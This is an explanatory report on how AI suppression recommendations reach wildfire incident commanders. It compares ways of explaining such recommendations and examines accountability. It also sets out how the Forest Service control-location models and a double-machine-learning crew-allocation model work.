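# Explaining AI Recommendations to Wildfire Commanders and Accounting for Them Afterwards

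## How AI recommendations reach a wildfire commander

Wildfire suppression means putting out a fire in forest, brush or grass, or limiting its spread. In the United States one person, the incident commander, runs the response to each fire and decides where crews go and where they will try to stop the flames. Commanders have had computer models for decades, mostly ones that estimate how fast a fire will move. Newer systems use machine learning (programs that pick up patterns from past data) or mathematical optimisation to produce a suppression recommendation, which is an output that favours a particular action, such as holding a given ridge or sending two crews.

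A commander who receives an AI recommendation must accept or reject it, sometimes within minutes, and may have to defend that choice to investigators months later. Both are hard without knowing why the system recommended that action. So it matters what an explanation contains, whether one short enough to read during a fire can also be accurate, and who is accountable when a commander follows the advice and it fails.

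### Who decides, and how fast

The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026) contains the federal rules for the Forest Service and the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, which brought together the Interior Department's fire programmes in January 2026. The agency administrator, an official of the land agency, sets the objectives for a fire and delegates to the incident commander the authority to pursue them. The administrator also approves the strategy and publishes it, with the reasons, in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS), the web-based system in which federal agencies document their wildfire decisions. Within those limits, the commander chooses tactics and orders, places and releases crews and aircraft. On a new fire, the first person to arrive who is qualified as an incident commander at any level takes command and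 keeps it until someone with the right qualification takes over.

Dispatchers open the incident record, process the commander's requests and track who is where. When fires compete for the same scarce crews, a multi-agency coordination group can decide who gets them. Its members are authorized to commit their agencies' people and money. The group ranks the fires and divides the crews, and dispatch carries out the decision. The group does not work directly with the teams on the ground. A program that allocates crews among fires therefore has a different user from one that proposes a control line (a natural or built barrier at which firefighters try to stop a fire). The commander may see the effect of the allocation program only when a requested crew does not arrive.

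In August 2026 the Forest Service put wildfire response, aviation, spending and resource allocation under one deputy chief. Field operations are unchanged, according to Roebuck (2026) in *U.S. Forest Service consolidates fire, aviation authority under one deputy chief*.

Fire behaviour analysts run the spread models and interpret the results. *Wildfire Management* (Howard, 2025), a Government Accountability Office testimony to Congress, reported that some officials wanted more long-term analysts on national forests and incident teams for this work. The analyst is the closest thing a commander now has to someone who can explain a model. Commanders on the two simplest grades of fire have no command staff, so they probably have nobody to ask about a model's results.

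Federal agencies grade fires from type 5, the simplest, to type 1. A type 5 fire takes two to six firefighters and is often over within a few hours of their arrival. A type 4 fire usually lasts one operational period, which is the time one plan covers (in practice about a shift), and needs no written plan. Type 3 fires can last several periods, and the agencies can bring in a full management team for types 2 and 1. Strategy is reviewed less often than tactics. Once an administrator has published a strategic decision, someone must reassess it every 1 to 14 days until the fire is out.

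For the first attack on a fire, Louis Ermigarat, a battalion chief with California's state fire agency, Cal Fire, wants crews on scene within 20 or 30 minutes. Crews that arrive that quickly can keep a fire to ten acres or less 95% of the time, he said in KSBY's *New company plans to use AI to help fire teams*.

A longer timetable can also shrink suddenly. On 27 June 2026, a helicopter crew spent the morning working on two fires on the Colorado–Utah border, and someone spotted a new blaze shortly after 12:30 p.m. Wyoming Public Media's *When tragedy strikes, America's wildland firefighters ask* (2026) gives the times from the initial report. Just before 3 p.m., the crew reported flames near them. Ten minutes later a helicopter was on its way, but the pilot could not land because of the smoke. At 3:19 five firefighters got under their fire shelters, and four of them died.

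Wyoming Public Media's *The feds investigated the deadliest incident this fire season* (2026) reported that federal investigators described fires that had merged and run more than seven miles in under three hours, with no aircraft observing them. The investigators also cited heavy reliance on trainees in dispatch and "cognitive task saturation", meaning that nearly everyone had more to attend to than they could handle. An explanation written for commanders also has to work for a reader who is that overloaded.

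### Detection, forecasts and three kinds of recommendation

Much of what is called wildfire AI makes no recommendations. In March 2026 an AI camera detected something that looked like smoke in Arizona's Coconino National Forest. Human analysts ruled out cloud and dust and raised the alarm, and firefighters contained the fire before it grew past 7 acres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026). The camera's output only indicates that there is smoke in a certain place. Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND pointed out in FireRescue1 that even after an accurate detection, people must still decide whether to send help, where to send it and whether to consider evacuation.

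A spread forecast does not determine the response either. The Rothermel model, a standard one in the United States, uses wind, slope, vegetation and moisture to estimate how fast the fire will advance. To rank one action above another, a system must also estimate what crews can achieve and weigh what is worth saving. A commander may disagree with either judgment even when the forecast is right.

The mildest kind of recommendation is a map of where firefighters can stop a fire. The Forest Service's Potential Control Locations tool uses machine learning to suggest where they should put their control lines, according to the World Economic Forum's *Catching fire* (2021). On a Colorado wildfire in 2022, the map showed a higher probability of success on the western side of the operating area, and responders planned and deployed on that basis, according to Howard. The U.S. Forest Service's *FireCon*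 describes a version the agency has since developed for more extreme weather. Such a map favors one course of action by rating one flank above another, even though it doesn't order anyone to take it.

A recommendation that assigns crews to fires is a more definite instruction. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fires grow under different levels of suppression and computes which crews should go to which fires. People make these choices now, under strain. Cody Turcotte, a firefighter with five engines at a fire in Spokane, Washington, told CBS News in *Firefighters struggle with staffing, equipment shortages amid record wildfire season* that sixteen hours into a shift, his supervisor said no help was coming. His team then had to leave, with houses still burning around them, for another fire that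 had nobody on it. A commander who lost crews this way would want to know why the other fire took priority over this one.

The most ambitious systems propose a course of action for a particular fire. In November 2021, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin announced work on one, the Cognitive Mission Manager. According to Robbins's post on NVIDIA's blog, *NVIDIA, Lockheed Martin Team Up With State and Federal Forest Services*, it combines live sensor data with data on vegetation, terrain and wind, predicts how the fire will spread, and recommends courses of action to incident command teams. Lockheed Martin's engineers had run the model on infrared recordings of Colorado's Cameron Peak Fire and hoped to put its predictions and suggested actions on cockpit displays. Colorado's state fire agency was a partner and "early adopter". This is the company's own description,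 and Robbins gives no accuracy figure and names no fire on which a commander acted on the system's advice. Much of the announcement is about a laboratory that the two companies had yet to build.

In January 2026 Lockheed Martin, the utility group PG&E, the software company Salesforce and the bank Wells Fargo launched a joint venture, EmberPoint. Lockheed Martin (2026) promised AI, autonomous systems and "integrated command-and-control technologies", with demonstrations that year. The release does not mention the Cognitive Mission Manager. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Martin, PG&E, Salesforce and Wells Fargo team up to battle wildfires* (2026), the partners had committed more than $100 million, and the first service would be firefighting intelligence. Jim Taiclet, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, said AI agents could supply, for example, a fire's perimeter and its most dangerous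 areas. Both are information, so EmberPoint may start with forecasting and offer recommendations later, if at all.

### What is in use in late 2026

The U.S. Wildland Fire Service's *Information Technology* lists WFDSS for recording decisions, WildCAD for dispatch and IROC for ordering crews and equipment among its major applications. The agency is "evaluating options" for using machine learning in fire modelling and resource deployment, among other uses. Jason Fallon, its division chief for wildland fire intelligence, told Axios for *AI's growing role in wildfire response* that AI is already ingrained in monitoring, detection and the movement of data. He said research like that of Boussioux and colleagues, which has yet to be peer reviewed, had potential, but "I don't think we know yet to what degree."

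The U.S. Forest Service sounds more certain. In the abstract of *Leveraging AI to Support Wildfire Response with Research and Innovation* (2026), it describes its researchers' AI tools as "rapidly applied to today's firefighting response". The two agencies do not necessarily contradict each other, since the Forest Service can cite its control-location maps, and Howard's Colorado case supports its claim. But the agency also uses the abstract to argue that its own model is better than what private vendors would offer, so the abstract is weak evidence of how often commanders use the tools.

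A recommendation that depends on a forecast is subject to the forecast's limits. Mother Jones reported that fire managers do not yet have an AI system they can rely on to predict a wildfire's movement accurately. The experiment behind that report used drone images of one prescribed grass fire, and machine-learning models predicted its spread well over short periods. A wind-driven fire in canyon country is quite different. Howard adds that AI may do worst at forecasting extreme fires because records of rare events are scarce.

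The evidence that course-of-action systems are in use comes from their sellers. EmberPoint's spokesperson told KSBY that the venture must go through a process with California's utilities regulator before it can use PG&E's wildfire data and fully deploy. Lockheed Martin's *Autonomy in the Air* has since stated that EmberPoint "has created" an open framework joining data from cameras, satellites and ground sensors. AI Infra Summit's *Autonomous Frontlines* (2026), the programme entry for a Lockheed Martin talk in September, calls the company's autonomous agents "critical" in Cal Fire search-and-rescue missions and lists "asset delegation" among their tasks. If so, software has already helped to assign crews or aircraft in California, but a conference blurb is not enough to establish it.

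### A convincing reason and a true one

Suppose a system recommends holding a fire at Mill Road rather than at the creek a mile behind it. The reason on the screen is that the road is wide and crews can reach it quickly. The commander knows the road, agrees, and sends two crews. Suppose also that the road's width hardly affected the model's score, and that a wind forecast from six that morning decided the recommendation.

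The commander had an explanation that was plausible (convincing to a reader) but not faithful (correct about what produced the model's output). A faithful explanation would have included the forecast wind. She was standing in a stronger wind than forecast, so she could then have rejected the advice on the spot. The explanation would also have needed to be short. A complete account of several hundred inputs and their effects would be faithful, but she could not have read it in ten minutes.

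Now the fire crosses the road and burns eleven houses, and the agency administrator asks the commander why she chose to fight it there. Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. She has that duty whether or not a computer advised her. If she repeats the reason she read on the screen, she gives a false account in good faith, and the administrator draws the wrong conclusion about wide roads. Liability, a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, is separate, so she may have to explain her decision even if she owes no damages.

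She may also have few written records to help her. The federal standards require a published decision once a fire escapes the initial attack or the objectives go beyond protection, so the fastest choices can come before any formal record. The handbook lists what a published decision documents, including risk ratings, costs and the agencies that agreed, but the list has no item for what a model recommended.

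### How advice becomes the default

Fallon told Axios that fire officials remain "in control of directing the strategy and action". They do hold that authority, but they could gradually stop exercising it.

The same commander might check the first few recommendations against the map, the weather and her own judgement, find them sound, and then check less because she needs those minutes for the radio. Crews might notice that she usually goes with the system's line and start loading for it before she has spoken. Accepting the recommendation would then take no effort, but refusing it would mean stopping people who are already moving and having a reason ready for afterwards. The recommendation would be carried out unless somebody objected, even though no rule had changed. Over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, would then be easy to fall into and hard to notice. This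 is conjecture about fire crews, and there has been little chance to observe it because the more definite kinds of recommendation are barely in use.

An analyst who doubts a smoke camera alert can check the picture, but a commander who doubts a recommended control line has no picture to check, and the fire may take hours to reach the line. Even if the line holds, she does not learn whether the creek would have held as well. She can go a whole season without the feedback she needs to learn when to distrust the system.

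Staff losses make this worse. CBS News reported that roughly 6,000 people, about 16% of the workforce, left the Forest Service in 2025, and employees said mid-level posts were vacant or filled by temporary replacements. Some developers see AI as the remedy for missing expertise. Thomas Grübler, co-founder of the wildfire-monitoring company OroraTech, told Vertical that organisations without deep firefighting knowledge will increasingly have to manage wildfires, and that he wants tools non-experts can use too. Those users would benefit most from the advice but be least able to catch its mistakes. Fallon gave the example of a road whose residents have no vehicles and need help to evacuate, a fact the model lacks unless someone has entered it. A chief who has worked the district for years is more likely to know about that road than a newcomer reading the recommendation.

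## Competing accounts of what a commander needs to be told

A chief who knows the district and a newcomer probably need different explanations, because they make decisions differently. Much of the evidence for that comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist whose firm interviewed fire officers for the U.S. Army in 1985. The Army was developing computer aids for its commanders and wanted to know how experienced people make decisions under pressure.

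### How experienced officers decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 city fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a demanding incident from beginning to end. The interviewer then went back over it with a timeline and asked what the officer had known at each point, what else he could have done and why he chose as he did. The interviews covered 32 incidents, in which the researchers found 156 points where the officer could have acted differently.

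Most officers considered only one option. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew from that what to do. Officers compared options at fewer than 12% of the points (18 according to the study's table, 16 according to its discussion). Many officers insisted that they had not made a decision at all. The researchers had doubted that anyone at a fire would have time for the textbook method, which is to list the options, score each against a set of criteria and pick the highest. They had expected officers to compare just two options, and thought that a radical idea.

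Klein's team called its explanation the recognition-primed decision model. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) told an audience of wildland firefighters that an officer who recognises a type of fire knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and how people typically respond. An officer who has doubts about that response imagines carrying it out and looks for where it would go wrong, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the response fails in imagination, the officer changes it or considers another, and chooses the first that works.

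One commander in the 1988 report had to rescue a woman hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. He thought of a harness and then a strap, and rejected both because they fasten at the front. He settled on a ladder belt less than a minute after arriving. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

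Expectations matter as much as the action. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the center of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers thought he had noticed that the fire was not behaving as such fires do.

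Klein and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that under time pressure people would ignore computer aids that offer options, or perform worse with them, and that aids which improve a commander's picture of the situation would help. If the first prediction is right, it is a problem for anyone selling suppression recommendations. Their interviews relied on memory, they had no formal check that two coders would classify a decision the same way, and they studied how officers chose without assessing whether they chose well. They presented their model as a hypothesis.

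Wildfire commanders seem to deliberate more than city fire commanders. In *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) followed two national management teams on a group of forest fires and examined 110 decision points with 17 of their members. At 51% of the points, people relied on recognition both to understand the situation and to choose the action. At 45% they compared options side by side, and choosing where to build control lines could require long deliberation. The coding was finer than in the city study, so the gap between that study's 81% and this one's 51% is not a clean measure of how wildfire differs. The typical decision took between five minutes and an hour, but nearly a third took less than 30 seconds, so a single design for explanations may not suit both.

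### One decision to explain

Suppose it is 2:40 p.m. and crews are cutting a control line along a ridge while a fire climbs the far side. A road runs a mile behind them, and nine houses stand between the ridge and the road. The commander is inclined to fall back to the road, but the system recommends holding the ridge. She has ten minutes to choose. A lookout has just radioed that gusts are reaching 28 miles an hour, while the system is using a forecast of 20.

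Researchers have proposed at least five kinds of display for a decision like this. The examples below are invented, but each follows one of those proposals.

### Why the ridge and not the road

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, thought that people who build AI explanations relied too much on their own sense of what a good one is. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a survey of more than 250 publications about how people explain things to one another. He found that people rarely want to know simply why something happened. They want to know why it happened instead of something else, and they expect one or two causes, not all of them. So he asks for a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason a model recommends one option over a named alternative:

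> **I recommend holding the ridge rather than the road.** Crews can finish the ridge line 40 minutes before the fire arrives. Falling back would give up nine houses.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's definition, under which an explanation must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative that did not happen. This keeps the explanation short. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds that an explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases and can leave out everything they share.

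An explanation that compares a recommendation with one alternative can be useless to someone considering another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea. If the commander is thinking of pulling everyone off the fire, a comparison with the road does not help her. A system that chooses the alternative itself could also choose a weak one, which would make almost any recommendation look good.

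Defenders of Miller's view can reply that the commander should name the alternative she wants the recommendation compared with. Klein's research suggests that this would be easy, because an experienced commander usually has one action in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* also reports that people ask why one thing happened rather than another when they expected something different, so the natural alternative is whatever she was about to do. But this does not help her when the system agrees with her, because she then has no such question to ask, even though both could be wrong about the wind.

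### The system's goal, reasoning and forecast

Mica Endsley's research on situation awareness suggests telling the commander more. She distinguishes three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. That summary comes from TracPlus' *AI Makes The Call. Who Answers For It?* (2026), a paper from a company that sells data services to fire agencies. Jessie Chen's agent transparency model applies the same idea to automated systems. Someone working with one should be able to see its goal, its reasoning, its projection and its uncertainty:

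> **Goal:** stop the fire at the ridge and protect nine houses.
> **Reasoning:** crews finish the line at 3:30; the fire arrives at 4:10.
> **Projection:** the fire reaches the creek below the ridge at 3:15.
> **Uncertainty:** if gusts pass 25 mph, the fire could arrive by 3:25.

From the last line, she learns that the lookout's report matters because the fire could now arrive before the crews finish. She had to work that out herself from the contrastive version.

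Wildfire commanders already get this kind of information from one another. Taynor and colleagues found that 88% of decision points depended on what other people had recently told the decision maker, and that at 85%, knowing what teammates were trying to achieve was critical. A commander who would want to know a colleague's goal has reason to want to know a program's goal too. If the system prioritizes timber while the agency administrator's objectives put houses first, the line stating the system's goal lets her see the conflict.

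The projection also lets the commander check the fire's progress. If a lookout reports flames at the creek at 3:00, she learns that the fire is ahead of the forecast while her crews still have time to leave. The officer in the burning house got a similar warning, but he had to rely on his own expectation of how the fire would behave.

All this takes longer to read, and the commander may be on the radio. A fixed layout would help, because she could go straight to the line she doubts. TracPlus warns that when a spread model supplies the projection, people gradually stop making their own and do not notice their skill fading. A clearer display might speed up this loss. A forecast tied to a place and a time at least gives her a reason to keep checking the fire, though busy commanders may not do so.

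### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 Miller proposed going further, with what he called evaluative AI. The system would show evidence for and against each option and withhold the recommendation:

Holding the fire at the ridge would protect the houses, and the line would be finished 40 minutes before the fire arrives. However, the slope below is steep, and there would be little time to spare if gusts pass 25 mph. The road already provides a wide break and crews can drive out, but holding the fire there would give up nine houses.

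*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on emergency medicine, explains the reasoning for showing users evidence without a recommendation. A recommendation is meant to solve the problem for users, whereas evidence helps them test their own ideas. Showing only evidence should leave a commander more in control and reduce over-reliance, because she cannot simply accept a recommendation she has not seen.

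The commander still has to weigh the options herself, though, and Klein and colleagues thought that people under time pressure could not make such comparisons. The four short lists resemble the textbook method that the officers in their study did not use. A result from Mastrianni and colleagues also weighs against this proposal, since the medical staff in their experiment did significantly better with AI than without it only when the display included a recommendation.

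A defender could answer that the commander does not need to read everything. If she favours the road, she can read only the points against it, which is a form of assisted mental simulation. Many wildfire decisions also allow enough time for a proper comparison.

That answer works better for an experienced commander than for a new one. Klein looked at 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause, ahead of lack of timely information. The lists supply information, but a new commander may not yet have the judgment to use it.

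Withholding the recommendation also doesn't make the display neutral. Someone still chooses which facts appear and in what order, and a list with three points for the ridge and one for the road effectively recommends the ridge. The proposal barely makes sense for a program that divides forty crews among a dozen fires, because the program's output is the allocation itself, and nobody could work that out from lists of pros and cons in ten minutes.

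### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, also a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to read. An explanation of a complicated model is a separate, simpler account of it, and wherever the two differ the explanation is wrong. If the model is simple, the commander can read the calculation itself, so she has a faithful explanation by design. For the ridge, it might be a scorecard:

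| Condition | Points if true | Ridge at 2:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Line finished at least 30 minutes before the fire | +3 | +3 |
| Crews have a second way out | +1 | +1 |
| Slope below the line steeper than 30% | −1 | −1 |
| Gusts above 25 mph | −4 | 0 |
| **Total (hold if above zero)** | | **+3** |

The commander can correct this one herself in a few seconds, without any technical knowledge. The lookout's 28 mph lowers the total by four points to −1, and the advice changes to falling back.

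Much of what Klein's officers knew would not fit on a scorecard, which is a problem for that approach. Klein and colleagues looked for simple rules that a novice could apply safely and found none. The rule "If the firefighters are in danger, remove them" is useless to someone who cannot tell that they are in danger. One officer judged from the spongy feel of a factory roof that the fire was burning directly beneath his men, and the researchers saw no way to describe that feeling to someone who had not walked on such roofs.

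The defence is that a scorecard does not have to include everything the commander knows. She can see that it has no row for the state of the roof, or for a crew that has been working since dawn, and allow for that herself. She might wrongly assume that a complicated model had taken such things into account. Such a model may be more accurate, but that has to be measured before anyone gives up readability for it.

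The first row has a harder problem. Stronger gusts would also shorten the 40 minutes, which is one of the scorecard's main inputs and comes from a spread simulation that she cannot rework by hand. Although the scorecard itself is readable, she also cannot tell from it whether a weight of −4 should have been −2.

### A tested record before an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London in 2019, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in 2021, put tested reliability ahead of explanation. They were writing about medicine, where the argument is that doctors most need to know whether a tool works on patients like theirs, and that an explanation cannot establish this. It may even mislead them. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which explanations raised medical staff's confidence in an AI system even when they thought the explanations were poor. On a fire, this approach might produce:

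> **Hold the ridge.** On past fires where the system favoured holding and crews held, the line held 41 times out of 50. The system has been tested in gusts up to 25 mph.

The second sentence gives the tested range, meaning the conditions under which someone has measured the model's accuracy. Gusts are at 28, which is outside that range, so even a commander who knows nothing about how the model works can see that the 41 out of 50 is now weak evidence of its accuracy.

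Someone has to build that record first. TracPlus recommends running a system alongside commanders before anyone relies on it, recording its recommendation and their decision, and comparing the two with what happened. This would be well worth doing, but nobody learns how the line not chosen would have fared, so the record provides the least evidence when the system and the commander disagree, which is when she most needs it.

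Miller's survey supports the opposite view. It found that people are dissatisfied with statistics as an explanation unless a cause comes with them. A defender of London's position could reasonably reply that satisfaction is the wrong measure, since a merely plausible explanation also satisfies people. But this dissatisfaction is harder to dismiss when the commander must account for her decision. If the fire crosses the ridge, the administrator will ask why she held that ridge on that afternoon. "The system is usually right in these conditions" is an honest reason for trusting the system, but it does not explain why that ridge was worth holding.

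### Deciding or ratifying

TracPlus offers a test for all of these displays, which is whether the system can convey the basis for a recommendation in the time available to act on it. If it cannot, the operator is only ratifying the recommendation, not deciding. The paper also suggests that buyers ask vendors to show what the operator sees when the system is uncertain and when its data has gone bad.

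Todd O'Hara, who wrote the paper, is chief executive of TracPlus, which sells systems that collect operational records. Its customers include Cal Fire and Australia's national aerial firefighting programme. The company therefore has a commercial interest in his argument that agencies should build a complete record of their operations before they adopt AI. He bases part of his case on two years of the company's data but gives no error rates from it. The test does not depend on that data and can be judged separately.

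The main merit of this test is that it ties an explanation to the time available, so a vendor cannot pass by supplying a forty-page technical report. The contrastive explanation and the scorecard would probably pass in ten minutes, as would the four-line display if radio calls did not interrupt the commander. The lists of evidence give her no recommendation to approve.

The tested record fails the test, because it gives no basis for choosing the ridge. Yet it would show the commander directly that the wind was outside the conditions in which the system had been tested. So the test is too strict in one respect, because people can make a real decision on the word of a source they have good reason to trust. One officer in the 1988 study sent crews into a burning apartment, and when they backed out because it was too dangerous, he accepted their judgment without checking because he knew they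 would have stayed if they could. At another fire, a captain told a commander who had not worked with him before that a roof was becoming dangerous. The captain had to climb down and repeat it face to face before the commander took it seriously.

The test is also too easy to pass. The commander at Mill Road understood the reason shown on her screen, so she would have passed without seeing the wind forecast that determined the recommendation.

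Another question in the same paper may be more useful to an agency, namely how often people check a recommendation against their own judgment before acting on it when they are under pressure and late in a long shift. For a single decision, it would help to ask the commander what would have made her refuse the recommendation. If she can name a condition, such as "gusts over 25", she was making the decision herself, even if she could not describe the model. She was probably just approving the recommendation if she has no answer, however clear the screen was.

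## Why a suppression model recommends what it does

A commander must know how a system uses wind before she can refuse its recommendation because of "gusts over 25." The Forest Service's established map of control locations does not use the day's wind. No display can make up for a missing input, so an explanation has to start with the model's inputs and what its developers trained it to predict. Two American models, that map and the program by Boussioux and colleagues that assigns crews to fires, have enough public documentation to check these things.

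### A map of where fires ended

O'Connor, Calkin and Thompson trained the original model on past fires (*An empirical machine learning method for predicting potential fire control locations*, 2017). On separate data, it classified final perimeter locations (where fires stopped for good) with 69% accuracy, without weather data for the individual fires. The developers have since revised it, partly based on experience with more than 200 large fires, according to *Modelling Potential Control Locations* (2022).

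According to technical notes from the US Forest Service, the current version divides the western United States into squares about 30 metres wide and scores each one. The inputs include nearby roads and other barriers, how hard the place is to reach, the shape of the ground, how fast a simulated fire would spread there, where and when the land has burned before, and ratings of how difficult suppression would be.

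The program learns from examples of success and failure. The developers used the perimeters of fires from 2002 to 2021 as successes and the interiors of the same fires as failures. From these examples, the program builds regression trees, each of which is a short chain of questions, such as whether there is a road nearby and whether the slope is steep, that ends in a number. It builds one tree, then another that reduces the first one's errors, and continues for many rounds. The score combines all the trees. There are too many for anyone to read during a fire, though a single tree is easy to follow. The developers also fitted separate models for 29 ecological regions, so the same kind of ridge can score differently in two parts of the West.

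Suppose the commander's ridge scores well. A faithful explanation might be "fires in this region have often ended at ridges near roads". She could easily take that to mean "crews can hold this ridge", which is a much stronger claim. A perimeter marks where a fire ended, but rain or bare rock may have stopped it there. A point inside the perimeter counts as a failure even if no firefighter ever went there. When a commander gives up a mile of forest to fight the fire from a better road, that whole mile goes into the training data as failure, although nobody tried to hold any of it.

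Past commanders' choices affect the scores too. Crews can drive in and out by road, so some fires end at roads because crews went there to fight them. Similarly, according to a February 2026 research summary from the US Forest Service, fuel breaks and the boundaries that planners draw before a fire influence containment as places where firefighters engage the fire, rather than as treatments that stop fire themselves.

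Young, O'Connor and colleagues, in *Containment lines, PODs and suppression success*, tried to separate these effects on one fire, which burned about 114,000 acres of Washington State in 2021. They modelled where the fire stopped and what predicted its stopping. They also modelled what changed the chance of stopping it, using only places where crews had worked on a control line, which excluded land that nobody tried to hold. Control lines were pivotal and extra personnel helped, while strong winds and dry air were associated with less success. The value of the boundaries drawn in advance depended on the context. The study separates what a commander needs to know, which is what would happen if she sent crews to the ridge, from what the map shows, which is where fires tend to end. However, a single fire cannot establish how much any of these factors matters elsewhere.

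### What 60 to 85% accuracy means

According to the U.S. Forest Service, a study of the 2021 to 2024 seasons found that the map classified 60% to 85% of control features correctly, depending on the severity of burning conditions. Accuracy here is the share of places that the model puts in the right category when researchers already know what happened there. A commander who reads "80% accurate" may mistake this for an 80% chance that a line on a particular ridge will hold.

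An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Say the model correctly rates 80% of the places where a fire stopped as good, and correctly rates 80% of the places where a fire burned through as bad. Its accuracy is then 80% on any set of places. How often a fire stopped at the places rated good depends on the mix:

| 1,000 places | Rated good, fire stopped | Rated good, fire burned through | Share of good ratings where the fire stopped |
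|---|---|---|---|
| 500 stopped, 500 burned through | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 stopped, 900 burned through | 80 | 180 | 31% |

Far more land lies inside a fire's perimeter than on it, so squares picked at random would look more like the second row. A commander chooses among ridges and roads, so neither row gives the odds that a fire will stop at the one she picks. Before she could treat the scores as odds, the developers would have to check, for example, whether fires stopped at about 70% of the places that scored 70%.

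Even a score that passed this check would apply to only one square. A control line a mile long crosses about 54 squares, and the fire can escape through any one of them. If each square had a 99% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole line would hold only 58% of the time. Neighbouring squares share the same wind and vegetation, so they tend to hold or fail together, and the real figure would be higher than 58% but still below 99%.

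The chance that a line holds also depends on how many crews are there and when they will finish. The map includes neither as an input, so the ridge gets the same score with two crews on it as with none.

### What FireCon adds and leaves out

The Forest Service built FireCon, the map's successor, to improve on the low end of that 60 to 85% range by accounting for more extreme weather and vegetation conditions. FireCon uses a neural network, a model with a very large number of adjustable weights, to produce a new map each day instead of once a year. The map shows how likely containment is and whether the odds are getting better or worse. Researchers and fire managers are assessing FireCon during the 2026 season, along with a 48-hour forecast. The agency reports that initial results suggest an increase in accuracy of "at least 10%". From 60%, that could mean at least 66% or at least 70%, depending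 on whether the increase is relative or in percentage points.

For the commander whose lookout reports gusts of 28 mph, a daily map is better than an annual one because its explanation could include the forecast wind, which she could compare with what the lookout sees. A neural network's score is harder to explain than a scorecard's, but a readable model that ignored the wind would not help her make that comparison.

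More seriously, the agency states that FireCon does not account for the safety of the public or responders. So a ridge could score highly even if the only way off it runs downhill towards the fire. An explanation that listed every input and its exact effect would be entirely faithful but still not mention the lack of a safe escape route, because escape routes are not an input. The commander has to learn about the omission from somewhere else, such as a fixed warning beside the score.

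The agency also expects FireCon to reduce firefighters' exposure to danger. It could, because crews who stay away from lines that can't hold spend less time near the fire. But the model ranks places by containment, so the safest place for a crew may rank low.

### Why more crews can seem to make a fire grow

The map's scores don't account for how many people will work in each place. Boussioux and colleagues needed to know what difference crews make, since their program divides a limited number of crews among many fires. That difference is much harder to learn from records, because dispatchers send the most crews to the worst fires.

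Here are four invented fires, two in light wind and two in strong wind:

| Fire | Wind | Crews | Growth by next day (acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | Light | 2 | 80 |
| 3 | Strong | 5 | 900 |
| 4 | Strong | 6 | 860 |

In both kinds of wind, the fire with one more crew grew less. Yet a straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 184 acres for each additional crew. The wind increased both the number of crews and the growth of the fires, so the crews appear to cause growth that the wind caused, a problem statisticians call confounding.

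It also occurs in the real data. In a simple regression fitted to historical fires, more crews were associated with more growth. A standard machine-learning model did little better, since its predicted growth rose with more crews over some parts of the range and fell over others.

If an agency used the simple regression and a commander asked why it advised against a third crew, "Each extra crew goes with 184 more acres of growth" would be a faithful explanation, because the model based its advice on that association. But it would be false as an account of what crews do to fires. Researchers can test whether an explanation matches a model, but that test would not catch this error.

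She would at least notice that something was wrong, because the claim is absurd. A smaller distortion would be harder to catch. If confounding had reduced the estimated benefit of a crew from 50 acres to 10, the explanation would give 10, which sounds reasonable.

### Double machine learning, step by step

The researchers used double machine learning to reduce the confounding. This method compares fires that had more crews than usual for their conditions with fires that had fewer. Let $Y$ be a fire's growth by the next day, $T$ the number of crews, and $X$ everything else in the data, such as the fire's size, recent growth, weather, terrain and vegetation.

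They first trained two models. One predicts growth from the conditions alone, $\hat g(X)$, and the other predicts how many crews such a fire usually gets, $\hat m(X)$. The researchers split the fires into three groups and predicted each group with models trained on the other two, so that no fire influenced its own prediction. Then they subtracted the predictions from what really happened:

$$\Delta_Y = Y - \hat g(X), \qquad \Delta_T = T - \hat m(X)$$

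For the four fires above, a model that looked only at the wind would predict 90 acres and 1.5 crews in light wind, and 880 acres and 5.5 crews in strong wind. What remains is this:

| Fire | Crews above or below usual | Growth above or below expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | +10 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −10 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +20 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −20 |

Wind is no longer a variable. A straight line fitted to these leftovers falls by 30 acres per crew, the average of the 20 acres each crew saves in light wind and the 40 it saves in strong wind.

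In the next step, a third model, $\hat f$, learns how the leftover growth depends on the leftover crews. The real version can bend and can vary with the conditions, so it could find the 20 and the 40 separately. To predict growth with any chosen number of crews $x$, the program adds the pieces back together:

$$\hat\mu(x) = \hat g(X) + \hat f\big(x - \hat m(X),\, X\big)$$

With the straight line, six crews on a strong-wind fire would give 880 − 30 × 0.5 = 865 acres.

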